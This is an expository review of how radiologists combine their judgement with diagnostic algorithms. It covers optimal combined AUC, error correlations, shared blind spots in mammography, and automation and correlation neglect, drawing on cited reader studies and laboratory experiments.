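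The model also gives a reason to expect standalone accuracy to matter. If an algorithm improves by picking up more clues at random from the same pool, its overlap with the reader stays roughly constant and its marginal value grows. This may be what happened in the Seoul experiment, where the stronger of two versions of one algorithm helped readers more. But products from different companies may draw on different clues, and an algorithm can also improve by getting better at what readers already do well, which raises v(A) but hardly changes v(A|H).

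### The optimal combined AUC

Under the normal model, this becomes a formula for AUC. Let the reader's suspicion H and the algorithm's score A both follow normal distributions, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Diseased and healthy patients differ on average by d_H on the reader's scale and d_A on the algorithm's. Within each group, the two scores have correlation ρ. A positive ρ means that when a healthy patient's image looks unusually suspicious to the reader, the algorithm tends to give it a high score too.

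Subtracting the part of A that H predicts leaves what is new in A. This remainder, A − ρH, is uncorrelated with H within each group. Its mean differs between diseased and healthy patients by d_A − ρd_H, and its variance within each group is 1 − ρ², so the separation in standard deviations is (d_A − ρd_H)/√(1 − ρ²).

The reader's score and this remainder are now two independent pieces of evidence. The best way to combine independent normal scores is to add them with weights proportional to their separations, and the squared separation of the sum is then the sum of the squares. So

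d'² = d_H² + (d_A − ρd_H)²/(1 − ρ²) = (d_A² + d_H² − 2ρd_Ad_H)/(1 − ρ²).

The optimal combined AUC is Φ(d'/√2), and under this model no other use of the two scores can beat it.

Take a reader with an AUC of 0.80, which corresponds to a d_H of 1.19, and two algorithms:

- The first algorithm also has an AUC of 0.80, and its scores are uncorrelated with the reader's. Then d'² = 1.19² + 1.19² = 2.83, and the optimal combined AUC is 0.883.
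- The second has an AUC of 0.85 (d_A = 1.47) and a correlation of 0.7 with the reader. Then d'² = (2.15 + 1.42 − 2 × 0.7 × 1.47 × 1.19)/0.51 = 2.20, and the optimal combined AUC is 0.853.

A reader could gain up to 0.083 from the algorithm with the lower AUC, but only 0.053 from the one with the higher AUC. Copying that algorithm's answers would give the reader nearly all of the 0.053.

The same formula gives the optimal combined AUC for this reader with other algorithms:

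| Algorithm's AUC | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.860 | 0.821 | 0.802 |
| 0.80 | 0.883 | 0.843 | 0.819 |
| 0.85 | 0.909 | 0.872 | 0.853 |
| 0.90 | 0.937 | 0.908 | 0.900 |

Within each column, a higher standalone AUC always allows a larger gain. But when the correlations differ too, an algorithm with a lower AUC can allow a larger gain. For example, this reader can gain more from an algorithm with an AUC of 0.75 and no correlation than from one with an AUC of 0.85 and a correlation of 0.7.

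The algorithm adds nothing when d_A = ρd_H, because the remainder then has the same average in diseased and healthy patients. For this reader and a correlation of 0.7, that happens at an AUC of 0.72. This algorithm would look respectable in a standalone test, but even a perfect user would ignore it. In the model of shared clues, the reader already has every clue that the algorithm has.

Even below that point, an algorithm can in theory help the reader. The formula gives an optimal combined AUC of 0.881 for an algorithm with an AUC of 0.5 when its correlation with the reader is 0.7. The algorithm's output contains no information about the disease, but it does contain information about the reader's errors, which a perfect user could subtract. Similarly, a thermometer can help correct the readings of a scale that drifts with temperature. Radiologists are unlikely to use a diagnostic score this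 way, so in practice an algorithm needs a d_A above ρd_H.

### Comparison with a second human

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured these correlations using photographs of everyday objects. They applied four levels of distortion to 1,200 images and had 145 people and five neural networks sort them into 16 categories. A statistical model then combined the answers of two people, two networks, or one of each.

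The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Amoei and colleagues cite a similar result from medicine by Zöller and colleagues, who compared doctors and language models on 2,133 written cases. The models' errors resembled each other more than they resembled the doctors' errors.

An algorithm can therefore be a better partner than another human even if it is less accurate. If correlations in radiology were like those in the photograph experiment, the table above implies that a reader with an AUC of 0.80 could reach 0.819 by working with an equally good colleague (ρ = 0.7). She could reach 0.821 with an algorithm whose AUC is only 0.75 (ρ = 0.4).

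Steyvers and colleagues use a stricter definition of complementarity than usual, in which a human-machine pair has to beat both a pair of humans and a pair of machines, not just its own two members. They found that this happens only when the human and the machine are about equally accurate. A pair of humans does better if the machine is much less accurate, as sometimes happened with AlexNet, the weakest network, and a pair of machines does better if the machine is much more accurate. A lower correlation between human and machine widens the range of accuracies over which the human-machine pair does best, but that range is still limited even when the correlation is zero.

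Under the usual definition, complementarity is almost guaranteed for a reader who uses the algorithm perfectly. The optimal combined AUC is higher than both individual AUCs unless the reader or the algorithm adds nothing to the other. But the margin can be tiny, as with the 0.853 and 0.85 above.

Their theory has the same turning point as the formula for d'. More correlation lowers the pair's accuracy only while ρ is below the ratio of the weaker party's ability to the stronger party's. Above that ratio, more correlation raises accuracy, because the weaker party's answers help identify the stronger party's errors.

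No participant saw a network's answers, so the experiment measures how accurate a person and a network could be together, not how people use advice. The pair's accuracy also depended on how much information each reported. On the most distorted images, it was 74.8% when the model combining their answers used both confidence ratings and corrected for each one's typical mistakes, but 63.6% when it used only their chosen categories.

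### Different correlations for diseased and healthy patients

The formula for d' assumes the same correlation in both groups. Mastrianni and colleagues studied two simple ways of using an algorithm when the correlations differ. In rule-out use, the algorithm clears every patient who scores below a fixed threshold and the radiologist reads the rest, so a patient counts as positive only if both flag her. In rule-in use, a patient counts as positive if either one flags her.

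Their main tool is the copula, a mathematical description of how two scores move together that leaves the distribution of each score unchanged. With it they can make the radiologist and the algorithm agree more or less often while keeping both ROC curves, and therefore both AUCs, the same.

Suppose the radiologist and the algorithm each flag 80% of cancers and 20% of healthy patients. Together they would flag:

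| | Rule-out | Rule-in |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers, if their answers are independent | 64% | 96% |
| Cancers, if they always agree | 80% | 80% |
| Healthy patients, if their answers are independent | 4% | 36% |
| Healthy patients, if they always agree | 20% | 20% |

Rule-out counts a case as positive only if both the reader and the algorithm flag it, so it works best when they agree on cancers and disagree on healthy patients. Its sensitivity could then be as high as 80%, with 96% specificity. If they instead disagree on cancers and agree on healthy patients, its sensitivity is only 64% and its specificity 80%. Rule-in works best in this second case and worst in the first.

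Mastrianni and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The area under a rule-out curve rises with the correlation in diseased patients and falls with the correlation in healthy ones, while the area under a rule-in curve does the opposite. They use a partial area because the algorithm's fixed threshold makes part of the curve unattainable. The proof covers four common copulas and any other in which a single parameter steadily strengthens the dependence.

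So two algorithms with the same AUC, and even the same average correlation with the radiologist, can suit different tasks. Using an algorithm to catch cancers the radiologist would have missed is close to rule-in, and a high correlation on cancers makes the algorithm less useful for this because it tends to miss the same cancers she does.

They then measured the correlations in three sets of mammograms:

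| Source | Algorithm's AUC | Radiologist's AUC | Correlation, healthy | Correlation, cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emory University, US | 0.789 | 0.847 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Karolinska, Sweden | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Radboud University, Netherlands | not given, but well above the radiologist's | 0.921 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

In all three, the radiologist and the algorithm agreed much more about cancers than about healthy women, which is the good pattern for rule-out. In the Swedish data, letting the algorithm clear about half of the healthy women would have raised the radiologist's specificity by 4 to 7 percentage points, depending on breast density, and lowered sensitivity by at most 0.2 points.

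The Emory algorithm was less accurate than the radiologists, but it could still have helped. With a strict rule-out threshold, the algorithm and radiologists together had higher sensitivity than the radiologists alone at false-positive rates up to about 15%.

The formula still applies when the reader's and the algorithm's scores are combined in a weighted sum, because the AUC then depends only on the average of the two correlations. For a reader who uses the algorithm perfectly, it gives an AUC of 0.879 at Emory and 0.928 at Karolinska. The Karolinska algorithm allows a much larger reader gain, 0.078 compared with 0.032, as its higher AUC would suggest. But most of the Karolinska gain could come from copying the algorithm, since the combination beats the better of the reader and the algorithm by only 0.018 there, compared with 0.032 at Emory.

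These figures are probably too optimistic. The Swedish radiologists gave only yes-or-no answers and the American ones used a coarse scale. Both formats tend to make correlations look weaker than they are. In the Dutch study, where radiologists rated each case from 0 to 100, the correlation for healthy women was three to four times as high. For the Swedish and American data, the researchers also had to guess the shape of the radiologists' ROC curve from a single point.

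The Dutch study included 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and the analysis used the radiologist whose AUC was closest to the median among 12 radiologists. Rule-out, rule-in and a mixture of the two all improved on the radiologist alone, but none of them beat the algorithm alone. Mastrianni and colleagues attribute this to the large gap in accuracy between the algorithm and the radiologist.

The radiologist may still have had something to add. An optimal combination of the two can never do worse than the algorithm alone, because it can give the radiologist a weight of zero. Rule-out and rule-in are cruder because they use only whether the algorithm's score is above or below a threshold, and then leave the remaining cases entirely to the radiologist, who is less accurate.

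### Shared blind spots

A correlation is an average over all cases, but for a radiologist who wants help with her mistakes, the algorithm's performance on the cancers she misses matters most.

There is good reason to expect readers and algorithms to make some of the same errors. Amoei and colleagues describe an experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program each ran a million tests. The versions failed on the same tests far more often than chance would predict. Theoretical work from the same period explains that some inputs are harder than others, so even programs with different designs will fail on them. A small, faint tumour in dense tissue could likewise be hard for both a radiologist and an algorithm.

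Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested this with 729 cancers from the Australian screening programme. In every case, two radiologists had reported the woman's previous mammogram as normal. Experts reviewed those earlier images and judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible and should have led to action. One algorithm detected 83% of these missed cancers and 90% of the rest, and a second detected 80% and 87%.

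By these figures, the better algorithm was about 1.6 times as likely to fail on a cancer that two radiologists had missed. Its sensitivity was also lower when two experts disagreed about where the cancer was (91%) than when they agreed almost perfectly (96%). So the cancers the algorithm misses overlap only partly with those that radiologists miss.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that adding an algorithm could catch over 82% of the cancers that double reading misses. This is hard to accept because the better algorithm also detected about 89% of the cancers that the experts could not see on the earlier mammogram even when they knew where to look. The algorithms were probably run on the later mammograms, on which the screening programme had found the cancers. If so, their 82% figure shows that missed cancers remain somewhat harder for algorithms to detect two years later, not that an algorithm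 would have caught them at the time. The researchers had also tuned both algorithms on cases from the same collection, although they tested each case with a version that had not been trained on it.

Interval cancers, which come to light after a negative screening result but before the next appointment, provide a more direct test because the algorithm has to find them on images that radiologists passed as normal. In the Norwegian study *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, the 10% of examinations with the highest algorithm scores included 93% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but only 38% of the interval cancers.

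Two small studies from 2026 also found low rates:

- In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, which used a three-dimensional form of mammography, an algorithm correctly marked 16 of 46 interval cancers (35%).
- In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, on women with previous breast surgery or biopsy markers, an algorithm located 3 of 18. It gave 10 of the 18 examinations an intermediate or high risk score, but in seven of those it had marked the wrong part of the breast.

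Many interval cancers could not have been found on the screening images by anyone, which may explain much of the gap between 93% and 38% that looks like a large shared blind spot. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists who reviewed 119 interval cancers saw no abnormality on the screening images in 69%, even in retrospect. In the tomosynthesis study, reviewers judged 41% of interval cancers to be true negatives.

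Why a radiologist and today's algorithm both miss a cancer doesn't affect their optimal combined AUC, because the cancer goes undetected whatever the reason. The reason does matter for the next algorithm, because better training could help it detect visible cancers that radiologists and current algorithms both miss, but not a tumour that has left no trace on the image.

There is also some evidence that readers and algorithms miss different kinds of cancer. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) set an algorithm's threshold to find about as many cancers as the average of five radiologists. Of the 95 cancers, the algorithm missed eight, seven of which were masses. Fifteen were missed by at least one radiologist, and of these only seven were masses and four were subtle asymmetries in the tissue, a type the algorithm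 never missed. With so few cases this is only a hint, but an algorithm that reliably caught asymmetries would help these radiologists more than its sensitivity suggests.

### Whether readers reach the limit

Error overlap limits how much a reader can gain from an output, but most readers are not perfect users. Amin and colleagues show that, for standard ways of scoring probability judgements such as squared error, the benefit of assistance splits exactly into two parts:

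actual gain = v(A|H) − cost of misuse.

The loss from misuse is the gap between the reader's decisions and the best decisions that the same information allows. If this loss exceeds the algorithm's marginal value, assistance makes the reader worse. This can happen when the reader treats the output as independent evidence even though it rests partly on what they have already seen, an error called correlation neglect.

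Readers who misuse the algorithm's output often fall far short of the best AUC the two could reach together. With assistance, the three chest radiograph readers studied by Ajmera and colleagues had an AUC 0.033 below the algorithm's own. The optimal combination has an AUC at least as high as the better of the two, so these readers fell short of it by at least 0.033, whatever the correlation between reader and algorithm.

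Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, found a bigger shortfall when they reanalysed an experiment on spotting deepfake videos. By their calculation, the algorithm's predictions contained about 65% of the available information about each video, and unaided people's judgements contained about 15%. After people had seen the predictions, their judgements contained only about 30%.

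Guo and colleagues also ran the cleanest available test of whether people gain more from a model that can add more to what they already know. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with one of two models. The models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%, but one used two facts about each house that the researchers had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them, while the other used only facts people could understand. The researchers estimated that the first model could reduce people's error by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the second.

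The model with more to add reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points, only slightly more than the other model's 6.0. This small advantage seems to have come entirely from one version of the display, which highlighted where the model had information that people lacked. With that display, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. If the groups were of similar size, the model with less to add must have done slightly better under the other two displays, at roughly 6.3 points compared with 5.9.

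This is a reason for caution about replacing AUC with marginal value as a forecast of reader gain. People didn't automatically benefit from the extra information, and it mattered whether they could see where it was. The task was also very different from radiology, and the participants were not experts.

For medical images, it is unclear how much algorithms differ in the new information they provide. Guo and colleagues compared five image models with radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays, using blood tests for heart problems as the correct answer. Each model added information to the reports and vice versa, but the models differed only slightly in how much they added. But they had all trained on the same images, so products from different companies could differ more.

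Readers can also lose some of the algorithm's potential benefit by rejecting correct advice. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, the radiologists who made the final decision dismissed 13 of the algorithm's correct detections. They had been shown these cancers, so the misses did not come from a blind spot shared by the algorithm and the radiologists.

Readers might occasionally do better than the formula allows, because it assumes that assistance doesn't change what they see. A mark on an image can make a radiologist look again and notice something she had overlooked. She then has better evidence than she had in the unaided session, so a limit calculated from her unaided scores no longer applies.

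The stroke study by Jeong and colleagues may be an example. Its readers improved from an AUC of 0.848 to 0.927 with an algorithm whose own AUC was probably about 0.87. According to the formula, even readers who used the algorithm perfectly could have improved this much only if their correlation with it was below about 0.10, much lower than the averages in the mammography data. The algorithm's AUC is a rough estimate, though, and if it was 0.90, a correlation of 0.29 would have been low enough. The algorithm's marks may also have helped the readers see strokes for themselves.

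## How readers weigh the algorithm's output against their own judgement

Readers can misuse an algorithm's output by giving it too much or too little weight, or by counting the same evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues designed their experiment to measure these mistakes in radiologists, and the August 2026 version of their paper describes them in detail.

### The experiment with 227 radiologists

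The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients at Stanford. The predictions came from CheXpert, an academic algorithm trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It used only the image to estimate the probability of each of several abnormalities.

The researchers independently varied whether the radiologist saw the algorithm's predictions and whether the radiologist saw the patient's clinical history, such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results. In each of the four resulting conditions, the radiologist gave a probability for every abnormality and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up.

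There were three versions of the experiment:

| Version | Radiologists | What each of them read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 patients, 15 in each condition, nobody twice |
| 2 | 33 | 60 patients in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | 50 patients, first without the predictions and then with them |

Version 1 rules out memory effects but cannot show how a radiologist's opinion of a particular patient changed. Versions 2 and 3 can show this, but version 2 relies on the washout period to limit memory effects, and version 3 always puts the assisted reading second. The three versions gave similar results.

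Most chest abnormalities have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai to assess every patient, and counted an abnormality as present if the average of the probabilities the radiologists gave was above 50%. The two broad categories in the main analysis are cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

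By this standard the algorithm had an AUC of 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining the algorithm's prediction with a radiologist's unaided report raised the AUC to 0.88, so most of the radiologists had a lot to gain.

When radiologists could see the algorithm's predictions, the average distance between their probabilities and the algorithm's shrank by 18.3%, but they got no closer to the panel's answer. With the image alone, their probabilities were 0.226 away from it on average. The predictions changed this distance by +0.003 (standard error 0.004), while clinical history reduced it by 0.009, or 4%. About half of the radiologists (48%) did better with the predictions.

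### Which cases gained and which lost

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. When the predicted probability of an abnormality was below 20%, seeing the algorithm's prediction brought radiologists' assessments closer to the panel's. When it was roughly between 20% and 60%, seeing the prediction moved their assessments further from the panel's and led to more wrong decisions about follow-up. There were too few cases with high predictions to say much about them.

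Grouping the cases by the radiologist's own unaided reading gives a similar but less reliable result. The predictions helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. Some of this would happen without any algorithm, because a radiologist who gives a healthy patient a 2% chance of disease can hardly improve on a second reading, so any random change will look like harm.

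The scoring also penalizes cautious answers. Suppose that 30% of patients with a certain kind of image have the abnormality. A radiologist who reports 30% for all of them is perfectly calibrated, but those reports differ from the panel's yes-or-no verdicts by 0.42 on average. Reporting 10% for all of them reduces the average difference to 0.34. So a radiologist who moves from 10% to 30% after seeing a middling prediction may be better informed but score worse.

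Agarwal and colleagues simulated readers who gave the AI's predictions too little weight but made no other mistake, and scored them in the same way as the real radiologists. The simulated readers improved across the whole range of predictions, so the real radiologists were probably making some other mistake too.

### The updating equation

To find out what, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation for how a reader's belief changes:

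log posterior odds = b × (evidence from the algorithm) + d × (log odds from the reader's own signal).

The odds of disease are its probability divided by the probability of no disease, so a 30% chance is odds of 0.43. The posterior odds are the ones the reader holds after seeing the prediction, and the last term contains the odds the reader would have given unaided. The evidence from the algorithm is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio: how many times more common that prediction is among patients with the disease than among patients without it. The weights b and d show how much the reader makes of each source. (This d has nothing to do with d'.)

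If both weights are 1 and the evidence term includes only what is new to the reader, the equation is Bayes' rule, the correct way to update a probability. Readers can depart from it in three ways:

- Automation bias is b > d. The reader gives the algorithm too much weight relative to their own evidence.
- Automation neglect is b < d. The reader gives the algorithm too little.
- Correlation neglect, which Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect, is a mistake in the evidence term itself. The reader counts all of the prediction's evidence instead of only the new part.

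The equation fit the radiologists' judgements best with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, and with an evidence term that ignored the overlap. This means the radiologists showed both automation neglect and correlation neglect.

A radiologist might think a patient has a 30% chance of disease and then see a prediction that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. If the prediction were independent of the radiologist's own assessment, the correct probability would be 63%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist goes up to only 40%.

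These weights are hard to estimate because nobody can observe how much a prediction adds to what a radiologist has seen. Agarwal and colleagues used versions 2 and 3, which had readings of the same patient with and without predictions. To measure how much the algorithm's output adds, they trained a statistical model to predict the panel's answer from both that output and the radiologist's unaided report. They also used other radiologists' readings of the same patient to correct for noise in the unaided report.

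The radiologists lowered their probabilities when the algorithm was confident that nothing was wrong, and they gained most clearly in these cases. This counts against another explanation considered in the study, that fear of liability makes radiologists willing to raise a probability but not to lower it.

The evidence for correlation neglect is stronger than that for automation neglect. Agarwal and colleagues recalibrated the radiologists' unaided reports by replacing each stated probability with the actual frequency of the abnormality at that stated probability. The estimates then became b = 0.60 and d = 0.64, so the radiologists seem to underweight the algorithm's output and their own judgement by about the same amount. The version of the equation with correlation neglect still fitted much better than the versions without it.

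### Why double counting can do harm when underweighting cannot

Suppose a reader orders a biopsy when the log odds of disease are at least t. Unaided, the reader's log odds are L, which is below t. The algorithm provides new evidence E, which the reader gives a weight b between 0 and 1 while keeping full weight on their own evidence (d = 1). If the reader now orders a biopsy, L + bE must be at least t. E must then be positive, so L + E is also at least t, and a perfect user would order the biopsy too. The same argument works in reverse for a reader who cancels a biopsy.

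This reader changes too few decisions, but a perfect user would make every change they do make. Some of those changes will turn out badly for individual patients, but on average they cannot make the reader's decisions worse. The proof requires d to be exactly 1. At the estimated 0.88, the reader also discounts some of their own evidence, which can make their decisions slightly worse.

Correlation neglect is more dangerous because it can move the reader in the wrong direction. In the earlier example from the normal model, the reader has an AUC of 0.80, the algorithm has 0.85, and their scores have a correlation of 0.7. Suppose one patient's image looks very suspicious to the reader, 2 standard deviations above the average for healthy patients, and the algorithm gives the same patient a score of 1.2 on its own scale.

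Taken alone, an algorithm score of 1.2 is fairly high, about twice as common in diseased patients as in healthy ones. But the algorithm's score tends to rise with the reader's suspicion. Among patients who look this suspicious to the reader, the algorithm's average score is 2.0 for the diseased and 1.4 for the healthy. A score of 1.2 is therefore evidence against disease, because among these patients it is about twice as common in the healthy as in the diseased. If 15% of all patients have the disease, the reader estimates a 48% chance of disease from the image. The algorithm's score should lower that estimate to 33%, but a reader who treats the score as independent of their own raises it to 65%.

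Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the evidence changed direction like this in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, the predictions moved radiologists 0.042 further from the panel's answer. In another 25.1%, the evidence pointed the right way and ignoring the overlap did not exaggerate its strength, and radiologists moved 0.095 closer. In the remaining 52.4%, the evidence pointed the right way but ignoring the overlap exaggerated its strength, and radiologists moved 0.032 further away. Weighted by their shares, these changes almost cancel out. The fitted equation gives the correct sign for all three changes but makes them much smaller, perhaps because the grouping again depends on noisy unaided readings.

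Correlation neglect can also make a reader worse than they would be unaided. Suppose the algorithm has an AUC of 0.65, so d_A = 0.54, while d_H is still 1.19 and ρ is 0.7. A reader who treats the two scores as independent adds them with weights d_H and d_A. The diseased and healthy averages of this sum differ by d_H² + d_A² = 1.71. If the scores were independent, the sum's variance would also be 1.71, but the correlation adds 2ρd_Hd_A = 0.91, for a total of 2.62. So d' = 1.71/√2.62 = 1.06, and the reader's AUC falls from 0.80 unaided to 0.77.

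The table below repeats this for stronger algorithms and adds a reader with the radiologists' estimated weights. Only the ratio of the weights affects AUC, so this reader gives the algorithm about 30% (0.26/0.88) of the weight it would deserve if it were independent.

| Algorithm's AUC | Perfect user | Ignores overlap, full weight | Ignores overlap, 30% weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.813 | 0.773 | 0.792 |
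| 0.75 | 0.802 | 0.797 | 0.802 |
| 0.85 | 0.853 | 0.848 | 0.829 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.884 | 0.853 |

The 0.813 in the first row depends on subtracting part of the algorithm's score, so 0.80 is a more realistic target there.

The two mistakes partly offset each other. When the algorithm's AUC is 0.75, a reader who makes both does as well as one who uses the output perfectly, because output that mostly repeats what the reader already knows should get little weight. With a strong algorithm, underweighting is the more harmful mistake. A reader who gives an algorithm with an AUC of 0.90 only 30% weight gains 0.053 out of a possible 0.100, and would do better to copy its answers.

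In this model, a higher standalone AUC still means a higher assisted AUC if the correlation and the reader's habits stay the same. But a reader who ignores the correlation and gives the algorithm full weight will get worse unless the algorithm's AUC is at least about 0.76.

### Overlap and the strength of the algorithm

Amin and colleagues work out more generally when correlation neglect makes assistance harmful. They reuse their model of shared clues, where λ is the overlap, but now assume that the reader gives the algorithm full weight and treats all of its clues as new. The task is to estimate a quantity, such as the size of a tumour, and the penalty for an error is its square.

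Let τ_H and τ_A be the strength of the reader's and the algorithm's evidence, each proportional to the number of clues, and let τ₀ be the strength of what everyone knows beforehand. The assisted reader's expected cost is then

1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The first term is the loss if all the clues were new, and the second is the loss added by overlap. Adding a very weak algorithm lowers the first term by τ_A/(τ₀ + τ_H)² and raises the second by 2λ times that amount. A weak algorithm therefore reduces the total loss if the overlap, λ, is below one half and increases it if λ is above one half.

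With more overlap, the algorithm has to be stronger before it helps. But if it is strong enough, it does better alone than with the reader, who keeps giving extra weight to the clues they share. Whether there is a range in between where the assisted reader does best depends on the overlap. If the reader's evidence is as strong as the prior knowledge, the formulas give these ranges for the algorithm's strength, as a multiple of the reader's:

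| Overlap | Unaided reader best | Assisted reader best | Algorithm alone best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | never | below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 67% | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 85% | below 1 | never | above 1 |

The middle range disappears when the overlap passes 75%. In general, this limit is ½ + τ_H/(2(τ₀ + τ_H)), so it is higher for readers whose own evidence is stronger.

At 67% overlap, assistance from an improving algorithm would first make this reader perform worse, then better, and eventually the assisted reader would perform worse than the algorithm alone. A hospital that found that an early version made its radiologists perform worse could therefore be wrong to conclude that a better version would too. At 85% overlap, assistance would always make this reader perform worse, because two sources with so many clues in common cannot differ much in strength.

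The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment seem to have given the algorithm's predictions much less than full weight. Weak algorithms therefore probably harm real radiologists less than the model implies, and strong algorithms probably help them less too.

Amin and colleagues suggest training algorithms to predict what readers miss, which would reduce the overlap. Such an algorithm might well have a lower standalone AUC than one trained in the usual way.

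### Laboratory experiments with decision aids

Psychologists have compared people's use of automated aids with the statistical optimum since the 1980s. Robert Sorkin and colleagues worked out the optimum for two kinds of aid. If the aid reports how strong its evidence is, the user should take a weighted sum of that evidence and their own, as in the formula for the optimal combined AUC. If the aid gives only a yes or no, the user should lower their own threshold after a yes and raise it after a no, by an amount that depends on how reliable the aid is.

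In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (2017), Bartlett and McCarley tested people against these standards. Participants recruited at an Australian university looked at images of blue and orange dots and judged which colour was more common. The split was 52% to 48%, so the task was hard. On some trials they had an aid that was right 93% of the time, which corresponds to a d' of 3.

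In three experiments with about 40 people each, participants had a sensitivity (d') of about 2 without the aid. The aid's d' was about 3 and its errors were independent of theirs, so an ideal user would have reached √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6. Participants gained 0.48, 0.55 and 0.58 with the aid, which left them about 1.0 short of that optimum each time and below the 3 they would have reached by copying the aid's answer on every trial.

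Correlation neglect cannot explain this shortfall, because the aid's errors were not correlated with the participants' own. Their thresholds show that they instead responded too little to the aid. In the experiment where the aid gave only a yes or no, the gap between participants' thresholds after a yes and after a no was 1.3 standard deviations, while the ideal gap was about 2.6. In the updating equation, this corresponds to a b of about half of d.

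These participants fell 0.65 short of the best use of a yes-or-no aid. Consistently moving the threshold half as far as they should have would explain only about 0.25 of that shortfall. They presumably lost the rest by moving it inconsistently, or by looking less carefully at the images when they had help.

People fall further short of using an aid optimally as the aid gets better. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021), Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. Only the two better aids improved performance, but people used both of them highly inefficiently. They used the 60% aid almost optimally, because the best way to use an aid that is barely better than chance is to nearly ignore it.

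*Leaving money on the table* (2026), an experiment with 127 people that also varied task difficulty, found the same thing. Aided performance fell furthest below the optimum when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when people most need to rely on the aid. The paper's supplement, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, explains how to compute the optimum for an aid that answers yes or no.

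If radiologists behave the same way, a better algorithm will usually help them more, but they will fail to use a growing share of its advantage. Standalone AUC would then be better at predicting whether reader gain rises or falls than at predicting by how much.

Judging dots on a screen is very different from radiology, but *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found similarly inefficient use of an aid when people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, and it notes the same pattern in visual search and numerical estimation. The low weight that radiologists were estimated to give the algorithm's evidence is also consistent with this pattern.

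### Objections to the radiologist experiment

The algorithm's apparent superiority depends heavily on the standard used to judge it, the average opinion of five experts, which can be wrong. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the panel with the average of the other participants' readings, the algorithm beat only 43% or 48% of the radiologists, depending on whether those readings were made with clinical history. On cases where the panel's opinion was clearly on one side, it beat 61%. If the algorithm was really about as good as a typical participant, it is less surprising that it did not help.

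The finding of no substantial average gain is more robust. With other standards for the correct answer, the predictions changed the radiologists' distance from it by between −0.006 and +0.019. The largest improvement, about 3%, came from comparing radiologists with the panel's average probability instead of a yes or no, which is fairer to cautious answers. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, counted right and wrong answers across 15 findings in the same data and found accuracy of 90.1% without the predictions and 90.6% with them. The average effect may therefore be slightly positive, but it is small compared with the gain the optimal combination would allow.

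Another objection is that CheXpert is an academic algorithm from 2019 that gives probabilities but does not mark the image. Agarwal and colleagues reply that it resembles the commercial products that followed. Still, its standalone AUC of 0.85 is lower than most in the reader studies with positive results, and the calculations above suggest that even readers who underweight an algorithm should gain from a stronger one. The experiment is good evidence about how radiologists combine information, but weaker evidence about how much a current product would help them.

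The radiologists also had little experience with the algorithm. They saw 50 example cases with its predictions and had to pass a short test on how it worked, but they did not find out after each case whether it had been right. About 60% had used some AI tool for radiology before. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort is probably not the problem.

Experience seems to change how much radiologists rely on an algorithm. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. This looks like declining automation neglect, but it could also be growing complacency, since agreeing more often is an improvement only if the software is right. Patient mortality did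 not change.

Feedback alone isn't enough either. Bartlett and McCarley told participants how reliable the aid was and whether each answer was correct, but the participants still fell far short of the optimum. But those sessions lasted only 45 minutes, and a radiologist might learn more over two years. Learning to allow for overlap may be harder than learning to trust an algorithm, because the radiologist has to notice which of the algorithm's correct answers added something new.

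### Leaving cases to the reader or the algorithm

If radiologists are bad at combining the algorithm's prediction with their own judgement, it may be better to let one or the other decide alone. Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether the algorithm alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the algorithm's prediction should decide each case. The choice depends on the prediction, the cost of a wrong decision and the cost of the radiologist's time, which they set at $10 per patient.

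For cloudy areas in the lungs, the algorithm should decide almost every case if a missed abnormality costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51% of the total, but most of those without seeing the algorithm's prediction.

Assistance helped radiologists most clearly when the algorithm was confident that nothing was wrong, but in those cases the algorithm alone did better than the assisted radiologist. When the algorithm was unsure, the assisted radiologist did better than the algorithm, but the radiologist did better still without seeing its prediction. That leaves few cases where the two should work together. If radiologists used the predictions perfectly, they would see one in every case they handled, and would share many more cases with the algorithm.

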